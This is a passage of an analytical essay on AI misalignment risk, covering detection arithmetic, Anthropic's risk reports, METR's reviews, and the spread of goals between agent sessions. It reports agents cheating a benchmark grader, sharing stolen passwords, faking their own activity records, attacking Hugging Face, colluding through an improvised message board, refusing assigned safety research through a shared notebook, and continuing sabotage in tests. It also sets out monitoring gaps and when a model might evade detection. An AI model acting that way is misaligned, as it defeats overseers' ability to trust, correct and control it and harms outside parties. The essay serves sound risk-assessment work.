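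The tasks and models differed, so the gap mainly shows that a rate applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. Multiplying one in twelve by 100 million office sessions would therefore give a meaningless number.

Most sessions also give the AI no opportunity to do serious damage. If only one in a thousand offers such an opportunity, and sessions turn harmful at random, then the 100 harmful sessions each year include on average 0.1 with the opportunity, or about one a decade. But if the opportunity itself triggers the harmful behaviour, all 100 harmful sessions include one.

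### Success or discovery

A company can reply that every attempt is also a chance to catch the model. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability d, the company catches the attempt and prevents any more. Otherwise, nothing comes of it and another attempt follows later. Let P be the chance that a success comes before a catch. Then

P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

because either the first attempt succeeds, or it comes to nothing and everyone is back where they started. Solving for P gives

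P = s / (s + d)

If s is 0.01 and d is 0.5, P is about 2%. If the company had no chance of catching the model, the model would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so the company's vigilance greatly reduces the risk.

The rate of attempts does not appear in the formula. Once there are enough attempts for either a success or a catch to be nearly certain, a higher rate only brings the outcome sooner. High volume therefore guarantees that attempts will happen but doesn't favour the model over the company. The separation between sessions helps the company, because the model knows no more on its fiftieth attempt than on its first unless an earlier session has left notes.

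However, P is sensitive to d. If attempts occur only where the company catches one in twenty of them, P rises to about 17%, even though the model is no more skilful than before.

Those two values of d could also describe two kinds of model. Suppose a company uses other sessions of the same model to review much of its work. If only the session that acts on the harmful aim has it, the reviewers are honest and might catch half of all attempts. If every session shares the aim, the reviewers might conceal the attempts, leaving people to catch one in twenty. The locally coherent model would then succeed before being caught 2% of the time, and the globally coherent one 17%. Good conduct in other sessions does protect people in this case, because some of those sessions check the work.

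Anthropic tested for this kind of collusion by having Claude Opus 4.6 monitor another instance of itself in situations where a misaligned model might deliberately overlook bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. But the samples were small, and another Claude model did most of the grading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that models can probably recognise such scenarios as artificial.

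### Attempts with a common cause

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that s and d stay constant. Attempts by one set of weights may break both assumptions, mostly to the company's disadvantage.

Suppose the company catches 95% of attempts in well-supervised work and 5% in the rest. If each attempt is equally likely to fall in either kind of work, d averages 0.5 and P is still 2%. But a single trigger might cause every attempt, and it might occur in only one kind of work. If the company doesn't know which, P is the average of 1% and 17%, or about 9%. P is higher, even though the average chance of a catch is the same, because a model in the poorly supervised work can keep trying there.

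Catching one dangerous attempt must also prevent later ones. A model may have ten unrelated triggers, and fixing one may leave the other nine in place. If each trigger gives the model a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 18%.

Late detection has a similar effect. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar notes that, by the company's own account, the earliest break-in by its models happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. At 100 attempts a year, about 25 more would occur during a three-month delay, and with s at 0.01, there is a 22% chance that at least one would succeed.

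Zvi gives a reason to expect s and d to change as models improve. A model attempts a dangerous strategy if the strategy might work and is worth the risk, or if the model isn't clever enough to see that it won't work. As models get better at judging the risk, the clumsy attempts might stop well before the competent ones begin. People often behave like this when failure would reveal who they are, waiting until they are cornered, about to lose the chance to wait, or very sure of success.

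Suppose the model now acts only when it has a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting caught. It would then succeed before being caught 86% of the time. This is much worse than 100 incompetent attempts, even though a company would see far fewer attempts during that period and might reasonably conclude that its training was working.

### What it takes to keep a secret

Such a model would need more consistency than the harmful act requires. If it has a lasting aim, it must recognise and pass up every poor opportunity, and it must answer every question about its aims without revealing them.

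The researcher who trains models to keep secrets expects questioners to extract them fairly easily. In the experiment the researcher has in mind, a model would be trained on a fairly varied set of examples to deny knowing some fact, such as who won the 2024 US elections. Someone who doesn't know the answer would then try to get it out of the model. The model could "confess" to the wrong result, and the questioner would have no independent way to tell, but the researcher still expects the secret to come out. Standard methods for making a model forget something don't really work either, which supports this expectation.

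The researcher offers this as a guess and doesn't equate hiding a fact with hiding a goal, but arithmetic supports it. If a model hides its aim successfully in 99.9% of conversations, the chance that it does so in all of 10,000 is about 0.005%. To have a 90% chance of hiding it in all of them, the model would need to be 99.999% reliable. One admission might not convince anybody, because models say many odd things, so a questioner would probably look for admissions that agree with one another.

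An aim that exists only in one context doesn't require this, and can stay hidden just because that context is rare. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even if it might be misaligned, makes this point in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* about ambitious misalignment, which might never come up during an audit because it appears only when a model is clearly in real use.

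The harmful session still has to conceal itself while it runs, and the files it changed remain afterwards for other sessions to find. Local coherence therefore removes the need to lie in ten thousand unrelated conversations, but the model still has a shorter and perhaps harder task, which is to hide a theft when it has never had to hide anything before. Anthropic also could not have relied on earlier concealment as a warning.

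One experiment falls between these cases. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by any means, including cheating on coding tasks. Zvi reports that in contexts with no grader or score, the resulting model still looked fairly well aligned and showed no sign of getting worse in general. When it had some idea of a grader, it cheated more, even on kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. When researchers described an impossible coding task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test called for not cheating. The same description hardly changed the behaviour of the model from before this training.

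A tester who announced the purpose of the test would therefore have underestimated the problem. But the model, whose aim was tied to a context, concealed its cheating inconsistently. It sometimes refrained from cheating for no good reason, and in two settings it kept cheating even after it was told that it was being tested for cheating.

Erratic behaviour can also make dangerous sessions harder to recognise. Suppose that in one session in a thousand, the model gets round some minor restriction just to finish a job, as Claude did on the websites. Among 100 million sessions, there would be 100,000 of these harmless oddities alongside 100 dangerous sessions. If a reviewer receives all the oddities and half of the dangerous sessions, only about one case in 2,000 is dangerous. A company that has grown used to the oddities could review a dangerous session and dismiss it as another one.

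### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's risk reports have gradually shifted their focus from whether a model has a lasting bad goal to what it might do in a particular context. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concentrated on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could motivate a model consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. But it also said that a model could cause a disaster by pursuing a dangerous goal only occasionally, or by making an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

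In April, Anthropic split its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview into the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that an attempt would succeed. It also discussed possible sources of context-dependent misalignment. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, and later training may not suppress every bad pattern the model picks up. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail when acting as agents. An unbalanced set of training examples can also cause bad behaviour, even if each example is harmless.

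Anthropic saw no reason to expect misalignment from these sources to be coherent, consistent across contexts, strategic or covert, so it didn't expect significant harm from it at the model's level of capability. Defenders of the local-coherence argument would object that this list groups properties that don't always occur together. An agent can be strategic for ten hours without being consistent across contexts, and Mythos 5's later behavior in its security exercise was close to an example of this. Anthropic was right about covertness in that case, since it found no attempt to evade oversight.

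The August report, as Zvi quotes it, counts a computation as misaligned if it meets two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Second, the computation influences the output or plausibly could. It doesn't have to be observable, so a model that schemes while giving a harmless answer can count as misaligned. Honest mistakes don't count.

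Anthropic then sorts misalignment by how widely it appears, whether the company already has reason to think it exists, and whether it is severe, meaning that it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each kind, the expected harm is

probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the company adds up the results. Its judgements were roughly as follows.

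| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate estimate | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

Zvi calls this decomposition an accounting identity, which is true by definition but not obviously useful because nobody knows how to measure its terms. The terms also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models are much better at hiding things than Anthropic thinks, in which case unknown misalignment exists with probability 30% and safeguards miss 80% of the harm. Otherwise, the figures are 2% and 5%. Multiplying the average chance of misalignment (4.8%) by the average share of harm missed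 (12.5%) gives 0.6%. The correct answer is about 2.5%, four times as high, because unknown misalignment occurs mostly in the case where safeguards are weak.

The formula allows for this if the last term is calculated assuming the misalignment exists, which here makes it 52%. Zvi's objection to the middle row of the table is much the same. If pervasive misalignment existed and nobody knew about it, Anthropic would have to be badly wrong about its models, and it would then be odd to trust its safeguards.

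### Noticing repeated attempts

Anthropic argues that a model inclined to cause harm that people could reverse would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that the company would detect at least one and could then limit the damage. This argument covers Anthropic's internal use of its models and applies to known and context-dependent misalignment. It excludes the slow withholding of effort, which Anthropic discusses separately. Anthropic considers use by outside customers less risky because they use the models less and tend to be more cautious.

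If the company has a 25% chance of catching any single attempt, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten. This makes the argument strong when there are ten attempts, but if there is only one, the chance of catching it is still 25%. The argument also requires all four steps to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about two in three.

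Zvi mainly doubts that Anthropic would recognise a warning sign if it caught one. The company already detects and tolerates a good deal of misbehaviour, so a warning sign would have to look different from that. His doubt has some support from the security tests he cites, where the company didn't notice the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents that nobody was monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that would confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have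 prevented the problem.

If people can repair a harm, it is acceptable to discover it from its effects. For irreversible harm, the company has to catch an attempt before one succeeds. Suppose each of ten attempts has a 25% chance of detection and a 5% chance of success. If the model makes all ten, the company has a 94% chance of catching at least one. But there is a 16% chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches any, which is high for irreversible harm.

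Anthropic therefore treats irreversible harm separately, arguing that it would probably catch and contain an exfiltration or a persistent rogue deployment before either caused catastrophic harm. This is somewhat convincing for a persistent deployment, which by definition lasts for days. It is less convincing for exfiltration, where the irreversible step may be over within one session, and it wouldn't apply to a single act that does its damage at once.

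### The assumption about hidden abilities

Much of the August argument rests on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine how the company evaluates and restrains them. If that is right, the lack of alarming evidence suggests that there is nothing alarming to find. The company cites tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

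Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. He has reservations because the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to recognize. Anthropic concedes that it could be wrong about this and that several of its other claims would then fail too.

Anthropic had considered the extreme version of this problem in April. To avoid getting caught, a model might do nothing harmful, or act only in ways that would stay unnoticed for months after its release. A clean record would then not be evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that any model up to Opus 4.6 had such a strategy, because the company would have expected to see earlier models try it and fail. This argument is reasonable when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. But Mythos Preview was a larger step than previous releases,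 and Anthropic said it was therefore giving the argument less weight.

The same report concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research questioned whether Anthropic's assessment would reliably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood thought the answer didn't matter much yet, since models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

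These doubts mostly apply to a model that hides something in every context. A model whose harmful aim appears only in certain contexts could get through testing without strong covert capabilities, because testing can easily miss rare sessions. Showing that a model lacks those capabilities is therefore only weak evidence that it has no such aim. Anthropic's stronger argument against the risk from such a model is that it would have to get many things right in its one harmful session, which current models can't do reliably. This protection will weaken as models improve.

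### METR's reviews

METR, which also measures time horizons, has reviewed several of these reports with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. Its March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6 agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was less happy with the reasoning. METR rated Anthropic's four general claims separately:

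| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Its limits would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |

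METR knew of some misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, none of it very severe, and suspected there might be more. It also thought Anthropic had done too little to find out how the model's behaviour changes when it detects that it is being tested.

METR's other major complaint was that Anthropic gave little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch new and worrying abilities. Tests of the model's ability to disguise its reasoning had not included training it to do so, and such training might have made it much better at it.

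In one of Anthropic's tests, however, Opus 4.6 did much better than earlier models when told to complete a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that methodological problems had probably inflated the score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

METR fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight pathways and "mostly" agreed about the other three: withholding effort, poisoning training data and swaying governments. These three take many sessions. METR probably didn't fully agree about them because Anthropic relied most heavily there on the model's lack of inclination, and METR thought the evidence for that was weaker than it looked.

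METR was also more confident because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence gets stronger as people use the model more, unlike evidence from a fixed set of tests. If ten million varied sessions pass without a serious incident of a kind people would notice, the rate of such incidents is probably below about one in three million. But public use mostly doesn't include the opportunities that an agent has inside an AI company, and people might not notice a well-hidden flaw within weeks.

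METR also observed in its review that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often a model would have to misbehave, or in what way, before the company would conclude that the model had dangerous coherent goals. Without that threshold, it is hard to tell whether a rare bad session is an isolated lapse or a sign of such goals.

METR was more critical of the February report's section on the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its position, and again criticised the company's use of a staff survey. That judgement concerns the speed of AI progress, not misalignment.

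Later events supported METR's uncertainty about the assessment. In September, after studying the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. These tests should catch the same failure if it recurs, but it is harder to say whether they would catch a different one. Anthropic admits that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

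### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 described the risk as "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic used the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it described the risk for Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The published description of Mythos 5 called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section, until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. Axios reported that the company raised its rating to "low" in August, citing the recent security incidents.

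Anthropic made the change as a precaution. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain of them, and it had not yet seen the transcripts of the UK institute's tests when it wrote the report. It seems right to give some weight to the possibility that one's whole argument is mistaken, especially just after a surprise.

Zvi considers the risk at least "low" and thinks "very low" was no longer defensible. Anthropic separately assesses the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned, and calls that risk "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it can't be "very low". Anthropic could answer that "very low" described only accidental misalignment through the eight pathways around which its argument is organised, but in that case it was never a rating of the total risk.

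He is also not convinced that ruling out the eight pathways rules out nearly every danger. A company's success with eight dangers it listed itself doesn't show how it would handle one it hadn't thought of. The list would be a fairer test if somebody else had drawn it up after the safeguards were in place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not when the report came out.

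Zvi leans towards calling the risk "medium", though he thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. As far as he can tell, nobody has strictly defined these labels. One company might use "low" for a 2% chance that a dangerous session succeeds before one is caught, and another might use it for a 17% chance.

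## How a goal formed in one session can reach others

In the earlier example, a model's chance of succeeding before it got caught rose from 2% to 17% if the sessions that reviewed its work shared its harmful aim. Training could give every session that aim. One session might also form the aim by itself and pass it to the reviewers. A model that began the week with only local coherence could then end it close to global coherence. Researchers call this deployment-time spread, because the aim passes between sessions while the model is in use.

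### A rare trigger and many readers

Alex Mallen made the main argument for worrying about this in a May 2026 post for Redwood Research. It has four steps:

1. An unusual situation leads one session to adopt a harmful aim. A very ambitious real-world task might do it, because extra computing power and influence over people are then both useful and within reach.
2. The aim is ambitious and long-term. Such an aim favours its own continuation, since it is more likely to succeed if more sessions work on it.
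3. The session has some channel to other sessions and uses it.
4. Enough of them take up the aim that the model becomes consistently adversarial.

Even flawless testing before release could have found nothing, because the aim hadn't formed yet. A model that acquires a hidden aim during training has a harder task, because it must behave well through nearly all of its training and testing before acting on the aim. Mallen therefore expects spread to become possible at lower capability than that kind of deception. He calls spread the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, but thought it quite unlikely with the models of spring 2026, which were too unreliable, too easy to notice and too poor at long-term planning.

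The second step gives an agent a reason to pass its aim on, which the research agent short of processors did not have. If an aim is too large for one session, other sessions can help with it. The argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that wants only to finish its own task, since it may look for help with that task but has no reason to make other sessions adopt its aim lastingly.

While the weights stay fixed, a goal can reach another session only through something that session receives, such as shared files, code, stored memory or public text. An agent with enough access might also change the instructions its company's software gives to other sessions. Later training is a slower channel, which can build what some sessions did into the weights of the next version. Mallen expects the channels to widen as companies give agents access to more internal material, store memories as numbers instead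 of words, and perhaps train models while people are using them.

A goal can spread from one session to others without any session planning to spread it. Models tend to continue patterns they find in their context, as the goal-drift experiments showed, so a session that reads a record of misconduct in a shared codebase might continue the misconduct. Mallen compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no obvious sign of the trait.

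### When one case becomes many

The arithmetic of epidemics gives a rough idea of what matters here. Let R be the average number of further sessions that take up an aim from each session that has it. If R is below 1, a single trigger leads on average to

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

affected sessions, counting the first. That is two sessions if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of sessions to reach or somebody stops it. With an R of 2 and the usual random variation (a Poisson distribution), about 80% of chains would not die out by themselves.

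Let R be the average number of other sessions that adopt a goal from each session that has it. This is the number of sessions that read what the affected session writes, multiplied by the fraction of them that adopt the goal. If 2% adopt it and each affected session leaves a note that 20 others read, R is 0.4 and the goal soon disappears. If the session can instead write to a file that 1,000 others load, R is 20. The same model could be safe in one company and dangerous in another that shares more between its agents. When R is small, halving the number of sessions that form the goal on their own halves the harm, but when R is large, one such session may be enough to spread it widely.

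These figures are invented, and nobody has measured R for a harmful goal. In the observed cases, what passes between sessions might be a habit, which is a way of behaving; a tool, which is a method, password or piece of information that helps a session with what it was already doing; or a goal, which is an end the receiving session would not otherwise have pursued. Behaviour that returns in new sessions after somebody deletes the shared material is probably a habit that training has built into the weights. If a session gives up the behaviour once it no longer helps with the assigned task, the session had probably adopted a tool. Mallen's argument requires goals to spread, although a shared tool can do plenty of damage.

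### Grok in 2025

For a period in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler in public replies on the social network X. Mallen cites this as a case of a character trait that arose by chance and spread through the internet during a deployment. xAI said at the time that a change to the software around the model had made Grok too ready to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

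The persona that passed between Grok sessions was a habit. There was no sign of a plan, and the posts were highly conspicuous. It is also unclear how much one session influenced another. If thousands of replies drew separately on the same hostile posts, they would have resembled each other even if no reply had influenced the next. The episode is good evidence that a model's conduct can change across many sessions after release, but weak evidence that an aim can spread from one session to another.

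### The message board at OpenAI

We can learn much more from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. OpenAI meant to keep most of its agents isolated from one another, but let them fetch software packages from a shared internal store. On May 12, 2026, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't get. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, and the collection became what OpenAI calls an emergent message board.

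OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. It believes they generalised from that to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then reinforced the practice. In one of the runs that produced the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

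On July 6, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the board. Its security evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were exchanging messages again by a different method. This is close to the test for a habit, because the behaviour came back within about a day after the messages had been erased. OpenAI thinks the earlier training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents. They may also just have reinvented it, since the agent that founded the main new board didn't know about the one other agents had started hours before.

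METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood researcher, describes what happened on the new boards. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't lead to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and by OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. About 1,200 agents joined the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

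Tools spread quickly among the agents, and no agent had to change its aim to find them useful. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents had developed a cheat that would produce the flag for any task. An agent that found working Hugging Face passwords posted them for everyone. A technique for faking entries in an agent's own activity record appeared in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined.

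It is harder to say whether goals spread. An agent with an impossible task already had a motive to fool the automated grader, so the board didn't create that aim. The plan to attack Hugging Face did spread through the board. About 20% of the agents were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read private files, and soon more than 90% were. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help everyone cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

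Even so, the agents seem to have shared the attack more as a means than as a goal. They mostly hoped to find out how the grader worked. One leading coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to break into, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that could have ruined their own task, to get information for the group. This is some evidence of a shared goal, but the recruiters looked for agents with little time left and told at least one of them that it had nothing to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag by cheating believed that the grader would disqualify it, so it had little to lose by helping others. If an agent had given up a task it could have passed, that would be better evidence that it had adopted the group's aim as its own.

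The board also allowed a campaign to outlast the session that began it. About ten hours after the founder set up the board, a new agent appeared with a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. This successor directed several lines of work involving hundreds of agents. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work derived from its assignments. But OpenAI had given both agents the same task, so the successor already had the aim when the founder passed on its knowledge and plans.

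Agents with separate tasks might have got in each other's way, like the three sessions on the shared server. These agents invented conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing work, which prevented some conflicts but not others. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time. The group also wasted an enormous amount of effort, spending days trying to deceive a grader that the agents thought would read their records. OpenAI had never set up that check, so they could have submitted the flags they had worked out on the first night.

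Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators identified, and activity then fell steeply. METR doesn't know why they stopped. It had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so its percentages are approximate.

The incident gives Mallen's third step a lot of support. Agents found a channel nobody had meant to give them, and hundreds changed what they were doing because of what they read there. The incident gives much less support to the second step, since the known motives all came from trying to pass the benchmark.

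### Doubts in a shared notebook

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a smaller case in which doubts about a task spread among several agents through a shared notebook until all of them refused the task. Zvi describes the case in the contents list of his commentary on the report as a refusal to find innovative misalignment techniques. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the agents refused parts of the task, and Anthropic found out from a manual review three days later.

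Here the agents passed on a judgement about whether to do the work. That is closer to a goal than a password is, because it turned agents against their assignment instead of helping them complete it. However, sessions of the same model might well have reached the same judgement separately, and the notebook may only have sped up their agreement.

Safety research sometimes involves creating misaligned models in order to study them. A company that relies on agents for this research has reason to worry if they refuse to look for new ways to make a model misaligned, even though such a refusal is hardly sinister and some people would approve of it. If one agent in fifty refuses, the company loses 2% of the work, but if that agent persuades the other forty-nine, the company loses all of it until someone notices.

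### Why Anthropic expected spread to fail

Anthropic had considered this kind of problem in its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview and in a section of an earlier report. The April report considers two things that a session might pass on. One is an unusual piece of text that brings out misalignment in any session that reads it. The other is a complex plan, with steps for different sessions and signals for coordinating them.

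Anthropic's main argument is that both would have to travel as text, through code, internal messages or posts that employees make on the model's behalf. Automated monitors read much of this text, and employees see some of it while working. If a large piece of it reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. The first attempt might also be detected even if it failed to spread, or it might succeed and produce misconduct that is easy to spot. Agents could try to encode their messages, but Anthropic had seen no sign of encoded reasoning in Mythos Preview's training, and recent models often struggle to invent complex ciphers that a monitor can't read.

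Messages on the open internet would get less scrutiny than those inside Anthropic. Anthropic thought the risk of a goal spreading this way was low because few customers had access to Mythos Preview, and because a goal that returned to the company from outside would face the same monitoring as one that formed there. Agents that planned together without any monitoring might find a way round the company's defences, but Anthropic thought this would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually showed.

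This is less reassuring if an aim needs to reach only a few sessions. Suppose the company has an independent 1% chance of noticing each session that takes up the aim. If 300 sessions take it up, the company has a 95% chance of noticing at least one. If only the five sessions that review a piece of sabotaged code do, the chance is about 5%. Anthropic similarly limits its claim to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair.

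The message board shows that text can be visible for weeks without anybody doing much about it. On June 27, OpenAI staff investigating a security alert traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that when they did try to deceive, they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people.

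Anthropic's monitoring also has gaps. Zvi, citing the August risk report, writes that the company's researchers manually review around 50 flagged transcripts a week. A filter first removes most false alarms, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the real problems. The monitoring skips steps in which a model uses no tools, and Zvi objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to try to persuade a user. He also infers that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews. Anthropic had said in April that people reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, so employees now seem to have fewer chances to notice a strange message there.

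### Mallen's answers

Mallen largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, and thought Anthropic's analysis of spread was much better than anything other companies had published. In May he found no explicit discussion of the risk in the documents for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. But he complained that Anthropic never mentioned its analysis in the later sections, where it reached its overall conclusions.

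He also thought the argument would soon expire, because it relied on the model being unable to make and carry out long plans without attracting attention. The summer's events suggest he was right to worry. OpenAI's agents were wasteful and quarrelsome, but they kept up a joint campaign for days. The campaign wasn't stealthy, though, so Anthropic's argument has held up better on concealment than on planning.

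Mallen anticipated two simpler defences. One is that a company's earlier models never spread an aim, so a slightly better one probably won't either. He finds this reasonable when successive deployments are alike, but he expects greater capability to make spread possible, so a clean record for earlier models is weak evidence about the next. The defence also requires the record to stay clean, and since the notebook case, Anthropic can hardly claim that nothing like spread has happened there.

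A company might also argue that a session doesn't choose when its harmful aim arises, so most attempts to spread the aim would come at bad moments and fail visibly. Mallen replies that a session with no good opportunity might not try at all. He makes an exception for aims that concern only the current task, because a session with such an aim can't wait for a better moment, so it may take more risks and get caught more often. OpenAI's agents fit that description fairly well.

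He is less worried about misalignment that spreads subliminally, through text that would look normal to a reader. He thinks this is possible, but expects that any serious misconduct it caused in current models would be noticeable.

Mallen wants Anthropic to add misalignment that spreads between sessions as a seventh pathway to the six in its April report. He also wants it to assess whether a model's motives stay the same throughout a deployment. He says the company now implicitly assumes that the motives it finds at the start are representative of later ones. He also suggests auditing models continually while they are in use and giving them a more stable character. Auditing would help with all three kinds of spread. A stable character would probably help most against the spread of habits and goals, and less against the spread of passwords, since even a well-behaved agent can use one it finds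 in a file.

### Testing whether a model carries on

Researchers can measure part of this directly by showing a model some misconduct and watching what it does next. The most detailed test of this kind is in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, for which the UK AI Security Institute tested four Claude models. The institute built 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company, varying the purpose and method of the research and whether the results would threaten the model's own continued operation.

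In the first part of the evaluation, the model does the research, and the institute checks for sabotage. It found none in any of the four models. In the second part, a separate model produces a realistic record of an agent that has begun to sabotage the work, including the agent's reasoning. The testers cut the record off partway and give it to the tested model as the history of its own task. The tested model can then correct the earlier sabotage and report it, or actively continue it.

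| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Active continuation of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% |

A test that measured only whether models start sabotage would have rated all four the same. The second part showed a difference between them, and also a difference in honesty. When the record contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why. This mismatch matters for spread because Anthropic's defence assumes that affected sessions will be easy to spot, and a session in which the model presents sabotage as ordinary work is harder to spot unless somebody reads the model's reasoning.

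The 7% does not measure how often a goal would spread from one session to another. The tested model receives a whole history that it may take for its own, which is a much stronger influence than a stranger's note in a shared file. Continuing the sabotage for the rest of one task also doesn't show that the model has adopted a goal it would pursue in other tasks, let alone pass on. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that every model, when asked, classified all of the prepared histories as tests. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual or might play along with the role the history gives it, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

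The percentages are still useful as a rough warning. If a shared file worked as well as an inherited history, a 7% adoption rate would push R above 1 once each affected session reached 15 others. At 3%, each would have to reach 34. The package store at OpenAI reached far more agents than that. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 and never continued the sabotage, which suggests that greater capability doesn't inevitably make models more susceptible.

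Researchers working with the institute are building a broader test that will also pass misconduct to models through memory files, shared code, web pages, messages from other agents and summaries of long sessions. The test should show how often models adopt the misconduct from each channel. To find out whether a goal has spread, though, the testers would also have to give the affected model an unrelated task afterwards and see whether it still pursues that goal.
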